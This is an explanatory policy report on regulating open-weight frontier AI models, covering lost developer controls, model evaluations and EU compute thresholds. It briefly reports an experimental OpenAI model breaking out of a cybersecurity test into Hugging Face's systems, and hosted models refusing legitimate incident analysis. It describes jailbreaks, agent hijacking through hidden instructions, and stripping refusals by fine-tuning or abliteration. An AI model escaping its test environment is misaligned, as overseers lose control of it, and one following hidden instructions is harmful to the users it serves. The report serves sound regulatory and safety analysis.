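# Regulating the safety risks of open-weight frontier models

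## What changes when a model's weights are published

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Weights, also called parameters, are numbers. A language model is a fairly short program plus a very large file of these numbers, which the program combines with the user's text to calculate a reply. To train the model, the developer starts with random numbers, runs the model over an enormous amount of text, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. Everything the model can do, from grammar to programming to chemistry, depends on that file. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The computing needed to produce such a file is very expensive,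 but copying the file costs almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original.

### Hosted, downloadable and open source

Most people know AI models as hosted services. The customer types into a chat page, or connects a program through an interface called an API, and the company's computers run the model and send back the reply. The weights stay with the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell their best models this way, while a user of an open-weight model can run the whole model on their own hardware or on rented machines (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*).

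A developer can offer a model only through its own services at first and publish the weights later. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, on its own apps and API on 23 October 2026. It promised on its Kimi blog to publish the weights by 4 November, and did so that day. Every user had to go through Moonshot for those twelve days, but since then only people who prefer its service have done so.

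Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source". Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, calls the term imprecise because developers don't usually release the training data or code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none came with the account of its training data that the definition requires. Some models are fully open. A Swiss public consortium, for example, trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

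Licences differ too. Z.ai, another Beijing company, wrote its own for its model GLM-5.3. More than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters carry fairly permissive licences that allow modification and commercial use, according to Hugging Face figures in *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起*, a Chinese technology-news item from 钛媒体. Licence terms matter a good deal under statutes that exempt "open-source" models. They matter less for safety, because the developer loses control of the model once someone downloads it, and a person planning a crime won't obey the licence.

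### What the developer can no longer do

A company that hosts its own model controls all access to it and can put content filters around it and enforce rules on its use, as the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Publishing the weights takes away four powers that depend on hosting the model.

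Publishing a model's weights makes it harder for the developer to monitor how the model is used. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's computers, so its staff can notice a customer who is piecing together an attack over many conversations. A downloaded copy doesn't have to send any data back, so the developer may know little more than how many times the weights were downloaded.

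A developer cannot enforce a ban on someone who has downloaded its model, because there is no account to close, and without monitoring it has little evidence to base a ban on. A determined user can get around a ban from a hosted service by opening a new account, but this takes time and leaves a record. The developer of an open-weight model can still sue over a breach of its licence if it learns of the breach and can identify the person responsible.

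Developers also can't force updates to a model's safeguards once its weights are published. When researchers discover a new jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, a hosting company can adjust its filters or retrain the model, and every customer gets the fix whether they want it or not. The developer of a published model can release a better version, but the old one still works, and people who would use the jailbreak have the least reason to switch.

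Lastly, the developer cannot withdraw the model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, describes this as the absence of a "kill switch". The UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make the old one obsolete sooner. How much these measures help depends on how quickly they are taken. GLM-5.3 had about 410,000 downloads within a month of its release on 4 September 2026, according to *Artifacts Hub*, Interconnects' index of open-weight models. Many of those downloads were probably automated or repeated, but a single surviving copy is enough for the model to start spreading again.

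### Why trained-in safeguards are cheap to weaken

Some safeguards are separate from the model itself, such as a filter that screens requests and replies, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. The UK AI Security Institute still considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as ready-made components for businesses that want a safe product.

Other safeguards are part of the weights and are published with them, but anyone who holds the weights can weaken these safeguards. A developer first trains the model on a vast range of text, which gives it its abilities, and then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Some of those examples teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning mostly changes when the model uses what it has learned and leaves the underlying knowledge largely intact. Someone else can therefore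 reverse the refusals with a little more fine-tuning, because the model doesn't have to learn anything new. Developers have tried fine-tuning methods meant to withstand such tampering, but the UK AI Security Institute reported that a few dozen training examples could undo them in minutes.

It would be hard to stop people from removing an open-weight model's refusals without also losing what makes the model useful. A criminal who removes them uses the same technique, on the same published weights, as a factory that adapts the model to its production line.

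Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better than adding safeguards afterwards, because an attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge rather than just uncover it. In research by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering the data was over ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. But filtering data on the scale of the web is expensive and error-prone, and some dangerous skills are closely related to useful ones. Moonshot said that it cut cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training. Constantin reports that the released version still solved 81% of tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without the cuts. Strong programming ability probably carries over to much of hacking,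 even without training on cyberattack material.

### From developer to end user

Between the developer and the person who types a question there may be several other parties.

Modifiers, who come first, produce modified versions of a model by fine-tuning it for a language or a trade, compressing it to fit smaller machines, or removing its refusals. They have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, the family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. One is Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, which AI Singapore developed with Alibaba for the languages of Southeast Asia. Modification quickly makes it harder to assign a model to one country. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that US organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*,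 which draws on Hugging Face's summer report.

Hugging Face, a New York platform with over 3 million public models, is the main model-sharing site. In the summer figures, 1.5% of the models (about 44,000) accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads ever. A site could therefore cover most of its downloads by checking a small share of its models. That would be less reassuring about misuse, because a version built for crime needs only a few downloads to do harm.

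Hosting companies run models on their own machines and sell access. They matter most for the largest models, which few people have the hardware to run. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of historical downloads, and those above 100 billion for about 1%. A host can monitor requests and close accounts, as the developer could before publishing the weights. But the host may care more or less about safety than the developer did, and a customer who dislikes its rules can look for another host. Sharing sites and hosts that handle other people's models are both distributors for regulatory purposes.

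The businesses that build products come next, followed by their users. BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, built a model for its factories on domestic open-weight models, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article from the state newspaper's website, People's Daily Online. The engineers on the production line use BOE's system and may never learn which model it was built on.

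One company can also hold several of these roles. Amazon developed the open-weight model Ergo, hosts it on its Bedrock cloud service, supports it in its programming tool and offers the weights on Hugging Face (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). A rule can therefore put nearly every duty for Ergo on one firm, whereas the same duties for a compressed copy of a fine-tuned Qwen running on a rented server fall on four or five parties in different countries, some of them anonymous.

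### Who makes the leading models

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the most capable open-weight model on 3 December 2026. It was about three months behind the closed frontier by the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The other leading Chinese models are GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

There were few US open models until the middle of the year, but there are now more. The leading one is Ergo, released on 1 December. The start-up Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling in July and later Inkling 2 Small, and Reflection AI unveiled Beam in October. Nvidia offers the Nemotron family, OpenAI offers gpt-oss, and Google and Meta also have open models. Amazon (2026) also compared Ergo with Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral.

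Chinese models are still more widely used. They made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the year to July, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), which carries a report by the state news agency Xinhua. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, were Chinese and open-weight. That ranking is a rough guide because it covers only traffic that goes through OpenRouter. Model names also go out of date quickly. For example, Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 after about a month.

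### What openness is good for

Lower prices are the most visible benefit of publishing a model's weights. Any hosting company can then offer the model, and the developer has to compete with all of them. The Hugging Face report lists GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $50. Revolut, a British financial company, replaced coding assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic with GLM for about 2,000 engineers. According to *综述｜中国开源模型在全球产业端加速落地*, a Xinhua report by 荀, 杨 and 康 (2026), a manager there said that AI costs fell by nearly 90%. That is the company's own figure, reported in Chinese state media, but the list prices make a large saving plausible. Competition also matters for political reasons. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Hall interviewed, objects to leaving the most powerful systems in the hands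 of a few companies.

A business that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send its data to anyone. European firms cite this, along with cost, as a reason for using Chinese models, and Orange, Renault and Siemens have said publicly that they use some. Models that run locally can also serve people whom hosted services don't. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to work on a phone with no signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market. Regulators worry that published weights can't be recalled, but this is much of the appeal for these users, because a downloaded model keeps working when its maker raises prices, changes its rules or goes out of business.

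Open models take developers more effort to use. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and 27% of respondents named the cost of infrastructure or computing as a challenge. Mozilla campaigns for openness, so it had no motive to exaggerate these difficulties.

Safety research also benefits from openness. An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a model learns how it behaves as released. An auditor with the weights can also test how it would behave after someone tampered with it, which is the more important question for an open-weight release. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers of hosted models give special access to people who study defensive security, but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get.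 Reflection AI goes further and argues that open systems are safer because more people can find and fix their weaknesses. Openness does let more people find weaknesses, but fixing them is less effective than in ordinary software, where updates reach most users, because repaired weights do not change the copies already downloaded.

Open-weight models can also do legitimate work that hosted services refuse. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but these refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead. An attacker would value the same lack of refusals. Hosted services could reduce this problem by giving verified defenders wider access, but a company may not have time to apply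 during a break-in.

Stoica also doubts that restricting American developers would achieve much once capable models are freely available elsewhere. The argument depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. It is persuasive for a model less capable than several already on Hugging Face, but much weaker for one more capable than all of them.

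Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, so a regulator has to make some decisions before release and others after. Before release, it needs a way to judge whether a model is unsafe, criteria for which models and companies a rule covers, and a list of what developers must disclose. It also has to decide what testing should come before publication, and whether any authority may demand those tests or stop the release. After release, it still has to deal with illegal content, set duties for distributors and assign liability for harm. Models released from another country are discussed last because they complicate all the earlier decisions. The developer may be beyond the regulator's reach, but people in the regulator's country can still download the weights.

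## How regulators judge that a model's safety is weak

People who call a model's safety weak may mean that it can do something dangerous, that it rarely refuses when someone asks it to, or that it refuses at first but gives in under pressure. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but when no such purpose was stated, it refused none of ten requests to build a working software attack.

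Capability probably matters most in judging an open-weight model's safety. Anyone who has the weights can easily remove the refusals, so a refusal score mainly measures what casual users will get. A determined user is still limited by the model's capability, so a small model that refuses nothing may be fairly harmless because it lacks the knowledge to help someone cause harm.

### How evaluators measure capability, refusal and robustness

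Evaluators measure capability with tasks whose results they can check. Most public results on open-weight models concern hacking, which evaluators test with both short and long tasks. ExploitBench, a set of short tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch for each. The model must build the most powerful exploit, or working attack, that it can for each flaw. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. Cyber ranges are much longer tasks, in which the model must break into a simulated company network and move through it by itself. The Last Ones, a range that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

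Refusals can distort a capability test, because a model that declines a task scores the same as one that can't do it. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, couldn't finish its cyber benchmark on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI deals with this by testing the capabilities of hosted US models with their outer filters switched off, though the refusals trained into the weights remain.

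In a refusal test, the evaluator sends a fixed set of harmful requests, and another model usually grades the replies. CAISI's private cyber set has 30 requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI also scores how much relevant detail a reply contains, since a model can agree to help and then write something useless. Its biology set measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a model that gave detailed but wrong instructions would look as dangerous as one that gave correct ones.

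Robustness tests measure how a model behaves under attack. CAISI tries 30 public jailbreaks and reports the most effective one for each model. It also tests agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Hijacking differs from the other problems because the user is the victim. A business that installs a model with poor resistance to hijacking may have its passwords stolen even if no one asked the model for anything harmful.

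Tests of open-weight models also need to cover tampering with the weights. An attacker can fine-tune the model or use "abliteration", which edits the weights to suppress refusals. CAISI didn't test any versions of GLM-5.2 altered in this way, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

### What they found

The largest differences come from an early evaluation, in which CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four US ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks in September 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models. That gap is large in both absolute and relative terms. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those on US frontier models to follow an attacker's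 hidden instructions, though a ratio alone can make a small risk sound large. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

GLM-5.2 did better nine months later. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, across four attacker goals and three places to hide the attack. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones. Public jailbreaks often made its answers to malicious requests less detailed. Its biology safeguards were weaker, and it answered sensitive questions more often than the US models did, though less often than other Chinese models. So the 2025 DeepSeek results don't describe Chinese open-weight models in general.

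SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 sounds much worse. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses). The cyber result is consistent with CAISI's, which also found no refusals when the technical work had no openly criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 seems to respond more to how a request sounds than to what it would accomplish. That is a weak safeguard even if nobody modifies the weights, because a criminal can leave out the motive.

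The UK and US government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together before its weights were published. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It didn't run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

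The newest results are for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI tested on three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with a model that Anthropic released in June under restricted access. According to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, which two OpenAI models had beaten shortly before. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, AISI did not need to jailbreak or modify it, and each successful attack cost about $42.

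Moonshot tried to cut cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training, but the cuts didn't keep the model below the level of one that Anthropic considers too dangerous to offer without restrictions.

None of these ranges had human defenders, and AISI warns that success on them doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network. One of the ranges, The Last Ones, also starts the model inside the network, includes a deliberately built path to the goal and has no penalty for setting off alarms. Irregular, a private company, tested a self-hosted copy of the model in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and found a similar pattern. The model did better on bounded technical tasks than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended research on real targets.

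### How far open models trail closed ones

Evaluators often express an open model's capability as the number of months it lags behind closed models. They find a closed model that performed about as well and measure the time between the two releases. It is hard to define similar performance across many tests of different difficulty.

CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory. Each model i gets an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

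p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best explain all the results together, then puts them on a scale where a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored that model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

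CAISI's results put DeepSeek's V4 Pro level with GPT-5, a model about eight months older. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro appeared only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because it committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand and included some that aren't public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark that developers know well, V4 Pro scored 74% against GPT-5.5's 81%. On PortBench, a programming benchmark that CAISI built and keeps private, it scored 44% against 78%. PortBench may simply suit GPT-5.5 better, but a developer can also tune a model to a public test or train on its answers by accident, so regulators should give little weight to scores that a developer selected.

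AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, relies mainly on 70 short tasks, ranging from 18 that a data analyst could manage to 8 for experts with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. AISI then ran each model ten times on The Last Ones.

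| Open-weight model | Tests | Comparable closed model | Lag | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months | AISI |
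| Kimi K3.1 Pro | New cyber ranges | Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months | AISI |

The headline gap of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On the cyber range The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and wasn't the best closed model at hacking even when it came out. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. For general capability, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external data that put the gap at four to eight months. Raschka's estimate for K3.1 Pro is shorter, at about three months, but it uses a different measure.

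Open models can become more dangerous even if they stay the same number of months behind closed ones. AISI's December results suggest that the gap has stayed roughly the same since July, but closed models improved unusually fast in the spring of 2026, and open models have now reached that level. AISI regards the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before everyone has access to similar ones. For a decision about a particular release, the model's capabilities matter more than how many months behind it is.

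### What a clean score can prove

If a model refuses all 200 harmful prompts in a test, its measured failure rate is 0%. Its true rate may be higher, because a model that fails occasionally can still refuse 200 prompts in a row by chance.

Let p be the true probability that the model complies with a harmful prompt. If the prompts are independent, the probability of no failures in 200 is (1 − p)^200. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

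(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149.

The model could therefore fail about 1.5% of the time. When a test finds no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. A model that passes all 30 prompts in a test the size of CAISI's cyber set could still fail nearly 10% of the time. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

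Even a 1.5% success rate gives someone who makes 100 independent attempts about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, and on a downloaded model nobody would notice the failures. AISI saw a mild example of this in July, when V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

The calculation also assumes that the 200 prompts are a random sample of what attackers will send, but attackers look for prompts that work and repeat them. The true risk could be well above the bound if the evaluator's prompts were unimaginative.

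Above all, the result applies only to the exact weights tested. Testing the original with 200 clean prompts, or even 200,000, doesn't show how a modified version will behave. To learn that, an evaluator has to tamper with the model and run the test again, and this requirement is also the main difficulty in designing pre-release tests.

Small samples limit capability results too. K3.1 Pro succeeded three times in ten, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. Mythos 5 succeeded twice in ten, which is compatible with a rate of about 3% to 56%. AISI is right to call the models comparable, and these results give no basis for ranking K3.1 Pro ahead. The ExploitBench results are firmer evidence of a difference, because K3 failed to run its own code in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models managed it in nearly half.

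### Whether the comparisons are fair

Much depends on which models the evaluator chooses for comparison. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported K3's 32.2% on the joint test beside an average of 76.2% for top US models that the institutes didn't name. On that comparison K3 looks feeble. But two weeks earlier CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5, both of which were publicly available. K3 was not far behind those. (Scores from different reports don't match exactly. GLM-5.2 got 21.4% in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint one, so small differences deserve little weight.)

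A company choosing a model may want to compare K3 with the best hosted service, but for a regulator who cares about marginal risk, the natural comparison is with GLM-5.2, the best model that people could already download. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, up from GLM-5.2's 24%, and reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, up from step 11. Comparing K3 with unnamed US models obscures this real increase.

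Refusal comparisons raise a similar problem. CAISI tested the safeguards of closed US models with their outer filters on and those of GLM-5.2 without any, because that is how people would use each model. The comparison is fair to users but doesn't show whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully than Anthropic did. A comparison with US open-weight models would test that better. The 2025 evaluation included one, gpt-oss, but the headline figure of 8% doesn't separate it from the closed models.

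National interest is a more serious worry, at least in CAISI's case. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. When it published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The same evaluation counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which may matter to a government but doesn't measure dangerous capability. Congress has added to the pressure. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment and warned that they may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

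CAISI's results don't look rigged, however. It reported that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking well. It also found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest US model on five of seven benchmarks, after finding in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more. Britain's AISI reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2's hacking ability using mostly different tests, though it isn't completely independent because Britain is a US ally. Chinese institutions also evaluate frontier risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is one such assessment, from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Agreement between Chinese and Western testers on the same model would be the most convincing evidence that the results are unbiased.

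Bias in the choice of models to test is harder to rule out than bias in the scores. CAISI has evaluated a series of Chinese models, including Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. A regulator who reads only these evaluations could easily conclude that open-weight models from US companies are safer, even though the evaluations mostly used US models for comparison.

A model could get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything, including legitimate requests. GLM-5.2 looks weak in SaferAI's test, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff turned to it when US models wouldn't help them investigate the break-in at the company. CAISI partly avoids the problem by using requests with an explicit malicious purpose, which a good model ought to refuse. A better test would pair each harmful request with a legitimate one on the same subject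 and report both refusal rates. Ma's *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (2026) found that safety results also vary with language, format and the method of evaluation, so a model that refuses reliably in English text may not do so in other languages or formats.

Closed models don't all have strong safeguards either. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because these models are closed, xAI and Google can at least patch the jailbreaks.

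### Evidence of real misuse

Test results show what a model could do for an attacker. The best public evidence of what attackers are actually doing comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) describes attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs originally meant for security testing that let an AI model plan and carry out a break-in. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors. The most prominent framework was Artex, which attackers reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

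The NCSC attributed the greater speed and lower cost largely to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This is an official statement that open-weight models contribute to real attacks. However, resellers provide illicit access to hosted models, so the statement does not show how much open models contribute compared with closed ones. If open models were unavailable, some attackers would presumably buy from resellers instead, although a hosting company can cut off a reseller's accounts.

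In AISI's July tests, a full-length run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the lowest price, an attacker could afford many failed runs, even with a less capable model.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the tools gave typical attackers no capability they couldn't already get. So its evidence supports the claim that AI makes familiar attacks faster and more numerous, but doesn't show that an open-weight model has enabled an otherwise impossible attack. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts saw a surge in the discovery of vulnerabilities but not yet a matching rise in their exploitation.

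A lack of documented misuse is hard to interpret. A company that hosts a model may publish the misuse it finds in its logs, but when someone misuses a downloaded model, investigators see only the attack and may never learn which model produced it. Public cases therefore tend to understate the role of open-weight models by an unknown amount. A regulator who waits for a well-documented case may also wait until a more capable model has been released. The NCSC expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027, and those closed models include the two that beat Zero Energy.

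## Deciding which models and companies a rule covers

A law needs a simple test for which models it covers, one that a developer can apply before paying for training and that someone else can check afterwards. Most legislators have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. They are mainly worried about what a model can do, but they can't wait for an institute to test it on a cyber range before deciding whether the law applies.

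### What each kind of line catches

Developers know their training compute early, because they have to reserve the chips. A compute threshold covers large, expensive, general models, which have usually been the most capable ones, but it misses smaller models that do more with less compute. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, raised this objection when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI bill, in 2024, warning that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous" (Kiowa County Press). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), other critics of the bill feared that a fixed threshold would eventually also capture routine development.

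A threshold based on measured capability addresses the danger directly. It would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro because of its results on AISI's cyber ranges, whatever Moonshot spent on training. But nobody knows those results until the model exists, and they depend on how hard the tester tries, so a developer that wants to stay below the threshold has a reason to test less thoroughly.

A revenue threshold is easy to check from a company's accounts and spares small firms the paperwork. But revenue is a poor guide to a model's risk, since a start-up can train a dangerous model on investors' money before it has many customers. It is an especially poor guide for open-weight developers, because other companies can host the model and collect the income.

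The number of users matters for harms that grow with a model's reach, such as bad advice to the public. But the developer of a downloadable model can't count its users, and one user may be enough to carry out a serious attack.

Openness is the easiest of these to observe, since the weights are either public or not. It would be a bad test on its own, because it would cover the huge number of small models on Hugging Face that almost nobody downloads and exclude the most capable hosted models. The EU does use openness in its rules, but to reduce a developer's duties.

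### How to calculate training compute

A good approximation for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For every token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

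6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well under half of the 10^26 threshold that three US states use. A model of this size crosses the EU threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens and the states' threshold after about 41 trillion.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 35 billion per token would take about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama. So Kimi K3's total of nearly 3 trillion parameters isn't enough to determine whether it crosses a compute threshold.

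Anyone can find a published model's parameter count in its files, but they usually have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. The developer's figure is also approximate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept estimates with an error margin of 30%.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU AI Act imposes basic duties on "general-purpose" models and extra safety duties on those with systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This test is only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even at 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means, but the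 Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends.

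A provider can contest the presumption by showing, for example with benchmark results, that its model isn't among the most advanced. The provider has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rebut the presumption by citing its safeguards, because the Commission regards these as ways to manage the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. This makes particular sense for open-weight models, because anyone can remove their safeguards.

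The comparison with "the most advanced models" works less well for open-weight models, because the Commission doesn't treat it as a fixed level and the standard rises with the frontier. The developer of an open model that trails by several months could argue that it no longer matches the best, even if it can do everything that alarmed regulators about the previous generation. The Commission can still designate such a model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent under the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. The provider can then request a reassessment only after six months and only with new reasons. Because released weights can't be recalled, a fixed list of dangerous abilities would be a safer test for open models.

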